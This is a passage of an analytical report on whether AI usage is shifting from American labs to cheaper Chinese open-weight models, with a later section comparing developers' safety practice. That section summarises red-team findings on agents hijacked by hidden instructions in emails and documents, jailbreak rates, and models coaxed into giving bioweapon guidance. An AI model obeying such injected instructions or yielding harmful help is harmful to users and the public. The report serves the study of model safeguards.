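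When the offer ended, both models doubled in price, although Luna still cost 80 per cent less than at launch. Their combined daily use nevertheless rose to 1.38 times its average during the discount. OpenRouter attributed the rise "mostly" to "a few whales", meaning very large customers. More than 100,000 customers had used the models during the discount, but only about 32 per cent of them used either one in the next six days. Because the totals depend so heavily on a few accounts, an elasticity calculated from them may reflect those companies' decisions more than the typical buyer's.

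It is also unclear how much of Luna and Terra's gain was use that moved from other models. Their share rose by 7.1 percentage points, while the share of other developers fell by 5.3 points and that of other OpenAI models by 1.9. But a developer can lose share without losing any work if total use grows. For example, if total use on OpenRouter grew by 10 per cent, from 100 tokens to 110, OpenAI's competitors would have gone from 93 tokens to 96 even though their share fell from 92.9 to 87.6 per cent. Most large developers did process more tokens over the period. Anthropic did not, which suggests that it lost some work to OpenAI, but OpenRouter pools all of the competitors, so its data can't show where the customers came from.

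### What slows switching and what speeds it

Most businesses switch models less readily than these discount hunters. Using data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025. The share using several had risen from about 25 per cent to 50 per cent in two years, but most of those firms still gave more than 90 per cent of their use to one model. The researchers think most were experimenting with the others. Azure offered a limited range at the time, and its customers mainly used OpenAI's models, so the data can't show how many firms would have split their work if Azure had offered Claude or more Chinese models.

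Companies also tend to stay with a developer when they change models. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that 11 per cent of enterprise teams changed provider in a year, while 66 per cent moved to a newer model from a provider they already used. It concludes that large companies usually add a developer without dropping the old one. Such a company can use a cheap model for new work, and its existing supplier may lose no business at first.

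Part of the reason is the work of switching models. Changing the name of a model in a program can take minutes, but instructions and tools tuned to one model may work badly with another. A company that spends a few hundred dollars a month on tokens would save too little to justify the testing that Lindy did before it switched. The biggest users are therefore probably the most sensitive to price, and they count for most in any measure based on tokens.

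Quality matters more for some kinds of work than for others. In late 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search-engine optimisation, but $0.17 for translation and $0.16 for legal work. On average, programmers chose the most capable models and translators the least capable. Translation had therefore largely moved to cheap models already, so a further price cut would mostly draw translation work from other cheap models.

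Routers reduce the technical work of switching. A customer can change models without signing a new contract or rewriting its connection, and can send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Fradkin found that in April 2025 the users of two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, were already dividing their use among Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and others. These apps let each user choose a model, which helps explain why the apps look much less loyal than the firms on Azure.

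New releases give customers a reason to reconsider which model they use. In the cases that Fradkin studied, use of a new model jumped at launch and settled within a few weeks. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2025) reports that most models on OpenRouter lose 60 to 70 per cent of their users in the first month. But the investment firm a16z concludes from the same platform that when a model lets users do something new, they switch to it and don't switch back. If both are right, a low price may persuade customers to try a model, but they will stay only if it does what they need.

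### Price and better models

Successful new models also often take no visible use from their rivals. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as use of the new model rose, while use of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. Use of Google's cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash grew quickly that month without an obvious loss for any other popular model.

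The clearest case of a low price is xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a closed model that was free in Roo Code when it launched in August 2025. It won a large share of OpenRouter's tokens within a week. Yet use of Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps the leading coding model at the time, kept growing at its previous rate. Demirer and colleagues conclude that Grok expanded the market. These comparisons cover only 20 days on either side of a launch, so they would not detect a slow loss of customers. They also can't show how fast use of Claude would have grown without a free rival.

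Price alone also does not explain how the use of open models changed in 2025. They were far cheaper than closed models all year, but their share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from about 25 per cent in January to 45 per cent in August, then fell back to 25 per cent by December. Demirer and colleagues link the rise to more capable open models and the fall to popular closed models such as Grok, which was also very cheap.

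Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a useful test of how much price matters to buyers because it was an open model but not an especially cheap one. Taboga reports that running a standard set of benchmarks cost $2,437 with K3, 29 per cent less than with GPT-5.6 Sol but 3.4 times as much as with Zhipu's GLM-5.2. K3 was also the slowest of the six models compared. Moonshot still had to pause new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Customers were evidently willing to pay much more than the price of the cheapest open model to get a better one. However, a small company can run out of capacity without taking much business from OpenAI.

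DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, came close to OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests and cost $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for o1-preview. Because it offered both strong performance and a low price, we can't tell from its popularity which mattered more to buyers.

The two effects probably work together. A cheap model's price hardly matters until the model is reliable enough for the task, and then price can decide the choice, as it did at Lindy. If so, each improvement in open models makes more customers of closed models sensitive to price, and Lisk's estimates from the winter of 2025–26 understate how much use would shift after a price cut today. The OpenRouter data don't show by how much.

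Researchers could use DeepSeek's August 2026 price rise for V4 Pro to test how strongly buyers respond to price. The model's closed rivals stayed on sale, so a researcher could check whether Claude and GPT gained use in the following weeks. But other hosts could keep selling the same weights at the old price, so customers could leave DeepSeek's API without returning to a closed model.

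## Where usage has moved, and how it is counted

Lisk's data end in February 2026, and use of open-weight models has grown a great deal since then. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, reports that their share of tokens on AI Gateway, a router run by the hosting company Vercel, rose from 7 per cent at the end of 2025 to more than 71 per cent in September 2026. Tunguz found a similar share on OpenRouter, 69.1 per cent, in a snapshot from 2026.

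Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that only 6.4 per cent of American businesses that bought AI in August used a routing platform, which Ramp treats as a proxy for using open-weight models. All three figures can be right because they measure different things among different customers. The table also includes a CNBC series on US companies that use OpenRouter, as reported by Quartz (2026), and the Azure data that Demirer and colleagues analysed.

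| Source | What it counts | Whose use | Latest value | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, via Tunguz | Tokens | Customers worldwide, many of them start-ups | Open-weight models: 69% (2026) | Covers named models only; misses use bought directly from developers |
| OpenRouter, via Quartz | Tokens | US companies | Chinese models: above 30% every week from 8 February to July 2026, peak 46% | Same customers, who can switch easily |
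| Vercel, via Banyan Hill | Tokens | Applications on its gateway | Open-weight models: 71% (September 2026) | Changing model takes one line of code |
| Vercel, via Banyan Hill | Estimated spending | Applications on its gateway | Open-weight models: 23% (September 2026) | Uses list prices, so ignores discounts |
| Ramp | Firms that pay for a routing platform | US firms that buy AI | 6.4% (August 2026) | Ignores amounts; the platforms also sell closed models |
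| Azure, via Demirer and colleagues | Models used per firm | Microsoft's cloud customers | Slightly more than half used one model (mid-2025) | Mostly OpenAI's models |

### Chinese models on OpenRouter

The study by a16z covers November 2024 to November 2025. OpenRouter gave the researchers records of billions of requests, which included the model, the number of tokens and the customer's billing country but not the text. Chinese open-weight models had as little as 1.2 per cent of weekly tokens in late 2024 and nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. Over the year they averaged 13.0 per cent, against 13.7 per cent for open-weight models from other countries and about 70 per cent for closed models. Use jumped when developers released strong open models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and much of the gain lasted beyond the first weeks. The researchers infer that customers were building the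 models into products, not just trying them out.

US companies adopted the Chinese models late. The models' share of these companies' OpenRouter tokens was 4.5 per cent in the first half of 2025 and averaged 11 per cent over the twelve months before the surge, according to Quartz. From 8 February 2026 the share stayed above 30 per cent in every week up to the July report, peaking at 46 per cent.

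The share has probably risen since. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (2026) that use of Chinese models grew sevenfold between March and August. That figure covers customers everywhere. Total use was also growing, so the share rose by much less than sevenfold.

OpenRouter's figures give a lot of weight to coding and creative role-play, which are unusually common on the platform. One programmer with a coding agent can use more tokens in a day than an office full of people asking for help with emails. Someone who chats with a fictional character on a cheap model may never have considered paying for Claude.

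Free offers also inflate token shares, because a free token counts as much as a paid one. Shares from the weeks when Grok Code Fast 1 was free or Luna was discounted partly measure what people will try at little or no cost.

Rankings of the most-used models can also mislead because they favour developers whose customers mostly use one model. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that in July DeepSeek's V4 Flash handled nearly a fifth of the tokens on Vercel's gateway, 70 per cent more than any other model. But Anthropic's customers spread their use over several models, which together handled 30 per cent of tokens, compared with about 25 per cent for DeepSeek's models.

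Suppose a top-ten list covers 60 of every 100 tokens and Chinese models handle 42 of those 60. A headline based on the list would give their share as 70 per cent. If they handle only a quarter of the other 40 tokens, their share of all tokens is 52 per cent. Tunguz's 69.1 per cent covers only models that OpenRouter names in its data, so it may overstate their share in the same way.

The largest omission from OpenRouter's rankings is requests sent straight to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as Tunguz points out in *Model release exhaustion* (2026). This biases the rankings towards cheap models, because a customer who wants only Claude has little reason to pay a router's fee, whereas one who wants to compare a dozen cheap models has a good reason to use a router. In late 2025, OpenRouter handled about 1 trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's API alone averaged about 8.6 trillion, according to a16z.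 Even in a week when Chinese models had 30 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens, they had only about 3 per cent of the combined total for OpenRouter and OpenAI's API. OpenRouter has since grown to about 250 trillion tokens a month, or roughly 8 trillion a day, by Sacra's estimate.

### Tokens and money

Cheap models always look less important when measured by spending, and a simple formula shows by how much:

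spending share = t ÷ [t + k × (1 − t)]

Here t is the cheap models' share of tokens, and k is the other models' price per token divided by the cheap models' price. If the cheap models handle half of all tokens at a tenth of the price, t is 0.5 and k is 10, so their share of spending is 0.5 ÷ 5.5, or about 9 per cent.

Vercel publishes both shares, so we can calculate k for its gateway. In the table below, the April and July figures come from Vercel's report on July, and the June figures come from its *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). The August figures come from Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and the September figures come from Banyan Hill.

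| 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Price ratio (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 11% | under 4% | at least 3 |
| June | 29% | under 4% | about 10 or more |
| July | 36% | 8.6% | 6.0 |
| August | 56% | 14% | 7.8 |
| September | 71% | 23% | 8.2 |

DeepSeek accounted for almost all of the early growth. Its share of tokens rose from under 1 per cent to 17 per cent in May, while its share of spending stayed near 1 per cent, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend* (2026). In July, open models' share of spending more than doubled because customers began using two more expensive ones, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. These were the first open-weight models on the gateway to earn much money.

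In its July figures, Vercel counted only models from four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai) as open-weight. The series therefore leaves out American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and is closer to a measure of Chinese models than its label suggests.

The two shares are relevant to different parts of the claim about safety. Share of spending better reflects what a lab loses when its customers leave, while share of tokens better reflects how much work the models do. Token share is still a poor guide to risk, because a single answer to a dangerous question uses very few tokens.

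### What businesses pay for

Ramp's data come from corporate cards and invoices. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) reports that the share of AI-buying businesses paying for a routing or model-serving platform rose from 4.5 per cent in January 2026 to 5.8 per cent in June. The share then rose to 6.1 per cent in July and 6.4 per cent in August, when these businesses made up 3.6 per cent of all businesses on Ramp. This growth was steady but much smaller than the jump on Vercel's gateway.

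Ramp uses these platforms as a stand-in for open-weight models and says that true adoption is probably lower, since a firm can use a router to buy only Claude. But the measure also misses companies that run Qwen on their own servers or whose programmers use a model built on Kimi inside Cursor. It overlaps with the OpenRouter data, since 71 per cent of firms with such a vendor in October used OpenRouter (Ramp, 2026).

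In June these firms spent a median of $248 per employee on AI, about 23 times the median for all AI-buying businesses ($10.59), and 96.4 per cent of them also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. Ramp concludes that open and Chinese models don't appear to be replacing the American labs.

The 96.4 per cent is weaker evidence for that than it looks. As The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026) notes, Ramp's index counts which companies pay a provider, not how much they use or spend. A company that moves nine-tenths of its work to DeepSeek but keeps a few Claude subscriptions still counts as an Anthropic customer. Lindy does too, because it still runs Claude for harder tasks. Ramp also found that these firms' median spending rose by 21 per cent between May and June. This is more informative because it suggests they were adding cheap models without cutting their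 total budget, but it doesn't show which providers received the extra money.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) estimates that 1 per cent of businesses account for 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses, and that most of that 1 per cent are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Companies like these are the most likely to use a router. If many of the biggest spenders are among the 6.4 per cent, the labs could lose substantial business while the count of firms barely changed.

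Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that firms new to AI still start with American developers, while advanced customers increasingly spend on open models. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern on Vercel's gateway. In June only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in production, but such models already handled 29 per cent of all its tokens. A minority of customers must therefore have been sending them very large amounts of work.

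### Use that no platform sees

The router data cannot include models that companies run themselves. Hugging Face download counts are a poor substitute because they measure how often a model is copied, not how much it is used. A company can download a model once and run it for a year, and an automated test can download the same model every night without anyone asking it a question.

Airbnb's Qwen models help handle 80,000 exchanges a day. If each exchange used 10,000 tokens, which is probably a high estimate for customer service, the total would be 800 million tokens a day, or about 0.01 per cent of what OpenRouter handles. Widespread self-hosting by companies like Airbnb could therefore add little to a count of tokens but much more to a count of people affected, since 80,000 exchanges involve many thousands of people.

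The mid-2025 data for Azure also give no useful share for Chinese models. Vercel, OpenRouter and Ramp don't measure how much people use chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek's own app. Ramp's data cover only the subscriptions that companies pay for, so they leave out DeepSeek's chatbot, which is free.

### Which work moves

Cheap models mostly gain routine work. Axios lists simple coding, summaries, data extraction and customer service as jobs that businesses can give to cheap models while keeping expensive ones for harder problems. On Vercel's gateway, the biggest change in July was in personal assistants, where Google's share of tokens fell by more than half and DeepSeek's more than tripled. In April, assistants accounted for 40 per cent of the gateway's tokens but only about 20 per cent of the cost, according to Vercel (2026).

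DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the gateway's coding tokens in July, but Anthropic collected more than 80 per cent of the money spent on coding. Vercel says this is because buyers first decide how good a model the task needs and then choose on price among models of that standard. "DeepSeek and Opus were never competing," it says. That may be true of Opus, Anthropic's more expensive line, but DeepSeek does compete with Anthropic's mid-priced models, since Lindy moved most of its traffic from Claude Sonnet to DeepSeek.

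The media and software company Thomson Reuters is a clearer case of displacement. In August 2026 it announced Thomson-1, an in-house model derived from Alibaba's Qwen, which will take over document-review work that had run on Claude. Its technology chief explained that a company can get good results at lower cost by specialising a strong open model instead of buying ever larger ones (Nolan, 2026, *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*).

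Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, shows that difficult work can move too. It used to build its product by customising closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It has since trained its own model, Harvey Tenet, on top of Kimi K3, and says Tenet beats Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks.

Tunguz's *Three forces are reshaping the AI cost structure* describes an earlier test in which Harvey gave 100 legal tasks to Claude Opus and to a version of Kimi 2.6 that Harvey had trained further on examples. Kimi fully passed 15 tasks and Opus 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The Kimi run cost $84 and the Opus run $954, or about $5.60 and $68 per fully passed task. Both models failed most of the tasks, and a law firm would have to pay someone to find the failures, which would narrow the gap in total cost. Harvey designed both the benchmark and the training.

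Cursor's Composer is also built on Kimi, so a programmer who picks it over Claude moves work from a model made by a lab that invests in safety to one derived from a Chinese model. It is less clear whether Qwen replaced a closed model at Airbnb and DoorDash, since public accounts of its use there don't show whether a closed model did the work before.

Thomson Reuters, Harvey, Cursor and Airbnb all adapted the weights of the models they moved to, which developers of closed models rarely allow to the same extent. Some of their reasons for leaving closed models would remain even if prices were equal.

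Customer service may be the next large category. In Kharazian's data, customer-support teams accounted for 13.3 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8 per cent in June. Engineering still accounted for 72 per cent. Kharazian considers customer-support work well suited to cheaper, faster models.

### Outside the United States

More than half of the OpenRouter use in the a16z study came from accounts billed outside the United States. Chinese open-weight models averaged 13 per cent of tokens worldwide in the year to November 2025. The average for US companies was lower, at 11 per cent, even though it probably covers a slightly later year. Since the Chinese share was rising, customers elsewhere probably adopted these models earlier.

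Customers may also have moved for reasons other than price. In June 2026, the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 for about three weeks. After that, a company in Europe or India could reasonably want a model whose weights it could keep. Fable's daily use on Vercel's gateway recovered when it returned on 1 July, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before. American customers also had reason to worry about supply, and Quartz reports that the suspension left many businesses looking for alternatives.

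Use inside China hardly appears in any of these figures. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there, so neither loses a customer when a factory in Shenzhen starts using DeepSeek. A worldwide count of DeepSeek's users would therefore exaggerate how much work DeepSeek had taken from American labs.

### Displaced use and new use

Vercel's reports make a rough test possible because they give growth in total tokens as well as shares. Total volume grew by 20 per cent in May, 29 per cent in June and 59 per cent in July. If the gateway's total in April is set at 100, the volumes are:

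| | April | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 100 | 246 | +146 |
| DeepSeek | under 1 | about 62 | about +61 |
| Google | about 40 | about 26 | about −14 |

Google did lose tokens in absolute terms. But even if all of them went to DeepSeek, they would account for less than a quarter of DeepSeek's gain. The rest was new to the gateway. Some of that use may have moved from elsewhere, because a company that switched from Google's own API to DeepSeek on Vercel would be counted as new.

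The answer also depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Google had kept its 40 per cent share as the gateway grew, it would have handled about 98 in July instead of 26. On that assumption, DeepSeek's whole gain could have come from growth that would otherwise have gone to Google. The assumption is hard to believe in full, because some of the growth probably happened only because DeepSeek was so cheap.

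Anthropic shows no such loss through July. Its share of tokens fell two percentage points that month, to 29.8 per cent, but its volume grew by about half, and it collected 65 per cent of the spending. Closed models as a group handled about 43 per cent more tokens in July than in June, although their share fell from 71 to 64 per cent.

Vercel calls the demand for Kimi K3 "new rather than diverted", but its only evidence is that older Kimi models kept most of their usage. That rules out a simple switch from older Kimi models to K3 but doesn't show whether K3's customers had been using Claude.

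There is better evidence that existing customers were moving work between models. Among teams that used more than 10 million tokens in both June and July, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. A quarter of the teams cut their cost per token by more than 30 per cent, and another quarter paid at least 20 per cent more, typically because they had been using very cheap models. Work also moves from cheap models to expensive ones, which a net change in share does not show.

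Displacement has become more likely since July. The closed models' share of Vercel's tokens fell from 64 per cent in July to 29 per cent in September, so they lost tokens unless total volume grew to at least 2.2 times its July level. Their share of spending fell much less, from 91 to 77 per cent, and a 19 per cent rise in total spending would have been enough to keep their sales from falling. Spending on the gateway had grown by 74 per cent in the two months to July, so closed models may well have lost tokens there while their sales rose.

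Anthropic's position on the gateway looks worse than that of closed models in general. Clubic's *IA : les nouveaux modèles deviennent obsolètes en seulement six semaines, selon Vercel* reports that Anthropic's share of spending had fallen to about 32 per cent by Vercel's November report, half of what it was in December 2025. The share had been 65 per cent in July, so total spending would have had to double in about three months to keep spending on Anthropic's models from falling. Some of the lost share went to OpenAI, which rose from about 9 per cent in December to nearly 15 per cent. Vercel's customers also used more image and video models, which may have further reduced the share of every lab that sells mainly text.

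Ramp's business customers show no sign of a comparable fall. According to Kharazian, their spending on Anthropic's tokens rose by 0.5 per cent in October, and their spending on OpenAI's rose by 2.1 per cent. In the previous two months, token spending hardly grew although volumes rose. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* attributes that slowdown mainly to falling prices for the most capable models and to efficiency gains. Cheap rivals may therefore be costing these labs money by forcing their prices down, even where customers stay.

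The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase reports that its AI costs have stayed flat while its token use grows exponentially. Tunguz takes this to mean that buyers spend their savings on more AI, so much of the growth would be new use. But if a company's total bill is flat and a growing share of it goes to open models, its spending on closed labs must be shrinking, even if much of its added use is new.

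Most of the tokens that cheap models gained up to July 2026 were probably new use, and Google was the clearest loser. Customers such as Lindy and Thomson Reuters have certainly moved some use away from Anthropic, and the same has likely happened on Vercel's gateway since the summer. Among American businesses more broadly, this shift is still too small to show in Ramp's totals.

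## How safety practice differs between developers

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax make the open-weight models that gained a lot of use on Vercel's gateway in 2026. If these companies take fewer precautions than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, work has moved to less careful developers. Whether they do depends on how one measures precaution, because a developer with a good published policy can still sell a model that is easy to misuse, and a lab whose models do well in tests can still cause a serious accident.

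### What developers publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, had seven outside experts grade the companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The experts worked from public documents, benchmark results and the companies' answers to a survey. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F 0. The table shows the results overall and in three of the six areas.

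| Developer | Country | Overall | Score | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | D- | C- | D |
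| xAI | US | F | 0.65 | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

All five American companies have published a safety framework, which is a company's policy on severe risks. The Future of Life Institute urges Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish theirs. Without a published framework, these four don't count as safety-investing labs, no matter how their models behave.

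xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows how little a published framework can mean. The reviewers found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team, and no procedure that links a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

The index gives companies marks for disclosure, so a careful company that published little would do badly. Information sharing has ten indicators, more than any other area. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey, according to an AFP report carried by NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral told AFP that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models.

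If information sharing is left out and the other five area grades count equally, the only change in rank is that Alibaba moves ahead of Z.ai. Anthropic averages about 2.4, OpenAI 2.0 and DeepSeek 0.1. This only partly answers the objection, because reviewers can't give credit for a risk assessment that a company keeps to itself.

The grades for current harms depend more on how models behave. On these grades, Z.ai and Alibaba both did better than Meta and xAI, and DeepSeek tied with Meta. The three leading labs are still ahead, but American developers do not all rank above Chinese ones.

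The gap in overall scores has widened. DeepSeek scored 1.02 and xAI 1.17 in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), and each scored about half that in July 2026. The three leaders' scores hardly changed. Stricter grading or changes in the indicators may explain some of the fall.

The index also doesn't cover Moonshot or MiniMax, and the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the worst of that summer's incidents became known.

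### Chinese rules and tests

The institute attributes the ratings of the three Chinese companies largely to China's regulations, not to their own leadership on safety. An earlier edition, the 2025 index, said China's stricter national rules may also explain why Chinese companies score poorly on Western-style measures of self-governance and transparency, according to Mreža's *Ocjene sigurnosti umjetne inteligencije vodećih tvrtki*, a Croatian article. A company that answers to a regulator has less reason to write its own public policy.

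But the Chinese rules have gaps. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, summarises an interview with Zhang Linghan, a Chinese law professor who specialises in AI governance. China's regulation of the most advanced models doesn't require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It relies mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

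China has its own testing programme. CAICT, a state-linked research institute, launched a safety benchmark in April 2024 and invites companies to register their models for assessment. In July 2025 it published results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). It classed one as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high. In another test, a Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output rose by 200 per cent under attack.

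CAICT has no obvious reason to make Chinese models look bad, so its findings are useful support for Western tests with similar results. But most of the results it reports are anonymous, so they offer little help to a company choosing between DeepSeek and Qwen.

Safety practice among Chinese developers changed quickly in the second half of 2026. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that the commerce ministry proposed a ban on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Tencent and Moonshot then released models with reduced offensive abilities, and Alibaba did not release the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model. Z.ai had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights in August.

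The Chinese government may care more about controlling a strategic technology than about protecting foreigners. Charles Li, an analyst at the security company TeamT5, sees the proposed controls mainly that way. The motive makes little difference to a potential victim abroad. Removing an ability from an open-weight model may also protect people better than training the model to refuse, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals.

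### The US government's tests

CAISI, the US testing centre, has published the best-known comparisons of American and Chinese models. In September 2025, it tested how models responded to overtly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used. DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, responded to 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also found that agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.

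CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) was less one-sided. GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier.

CAISI tested agent hijacking by having each model work through invented emails, calendar entries and documents, some of which contained hostile instructions. It tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, including one from DeepSeek's V4 family, but not for as long as the closed American models.

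This result matters for companies like Lindy, which runs its email assistant mostly on a DeepSeek V4 model. Z.ai's model might have been safer for that job, but also more expensive.

In CAISI's misuse tests, the model refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten longer tasks that involved building tools to exploit software flaws. Its refusals therefore seem to depend on whether a request sounds malicious, and an attacker can easily avoid sounding malicious.

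In one test, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct, so it doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone who wanted to do harm.

Later that month, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reported that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The institutes mainly measured ability, as the next table shows. The first row comes from a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The other two come from a benchmark of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser.

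| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through a 32-step network attack | step 17 | step 11 | step 28.5 |
| Score for exploiting software flaws | 32% | 24% | not given as one figure |
| Flaws exploited to the most serious level | 0 of 41 | not given | 20 of 41, on average |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts. The network had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, so this doesn't show that the model could break into a well-protected company.

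These figures make it harder to rank developers by safeguards alone, because Kimi K3 didn't refuse but was also much less able to do serious damage than the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. The public would use those models with the safeguards on, so the risk would depend on how well the safeguards work.

CAISI's results need some care because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate advanced Chinese models. When it published the DeepSeek results, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said they made clear that "American AI dominates". CAISI also measures how far models repeat Chinese government positions, which matters to the US government but has little to do with misuse or accidents. Its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late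 2025 covered ability and censorship but not safeguards.

Two choices in the design of CAISI's evaluations favour the American models. First, the American models in the DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 evaluations all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs with the highest safety grades, so the comparison leaves out Grok. Second, CAISI tested the safeguards of American models as the public gets them, with classifiers running, but ran GLM-5.2 and the other Chinese models on its own servers without added filters. This fairly tests what a company gets if it self-hosts, but CAISI warns that results may differ on the developers' own APIs.

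Still, CAISI published findings favorable to Z.ai, and the British institute publicly endorsed the Kimi K3 results. The more important check is whether testers outside government find the same pattern.

### What other testers find

DeepSeek does poorly in most safety assessments. Ubicloud, a cloud company with a commercial interest in the subject, compared three open-weight models with Claude on five common safety tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 78.9 out of 100, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra averaged 93.6, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored almost the same as Claude.

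That result for Kimi K2.6 shows how misleading common tests can be. A determined tester who adapts to the model can get harmful answers that a fixed list of prompts would not. Most of the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests, and previously published jailbreaks no longer worked on them. But the security company Mindgard found in July 2026 that it could persuade Kimi K2.6 and another Kimi model to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Vallance (2026), in *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, reports that Moonshot began an internal review and was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

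Chinese models also differ a great deal from each other. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports a test by the software company Holistic AI in which MiniMax M2 and Claude both resisted every jailbreak, DeepSeek's model resisted 87 per cent, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted only 42 per cent. Two of Alibaba's models scored 84 and 32 per cent, so results can vary widely even between models from the same developer. Holistic AI sells AI risk management services, and the models it tested are now old.

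The differences among American developers are just as large. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four closed American models with several hundred thousand prompts. It estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

FAR.AI found that jailbreaking Grok 4.5 cost $58 across chemical, biological and cyber threats, and $24 for cyber threats alone. Jailbreaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that one would cost more than $14,000. These figures apply to an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools, so the ratios between them are more informative than the dollar amounts.

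Grok also scored near the bottom in an older comparison that includes Chinese models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected scores from AIR-Bench, a Stanford test of whether models refuse harmful requests. GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.90, Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 0.79, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.74, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.48 and Grok-4 scored 0.40. Grok-4 also scored below R1 on a second set of Stanford tests (Future of Life Institute, 2025). CAISI might have reached the opposite conclusion about which country's models were safer if it had compared DeepSeek with xAI.

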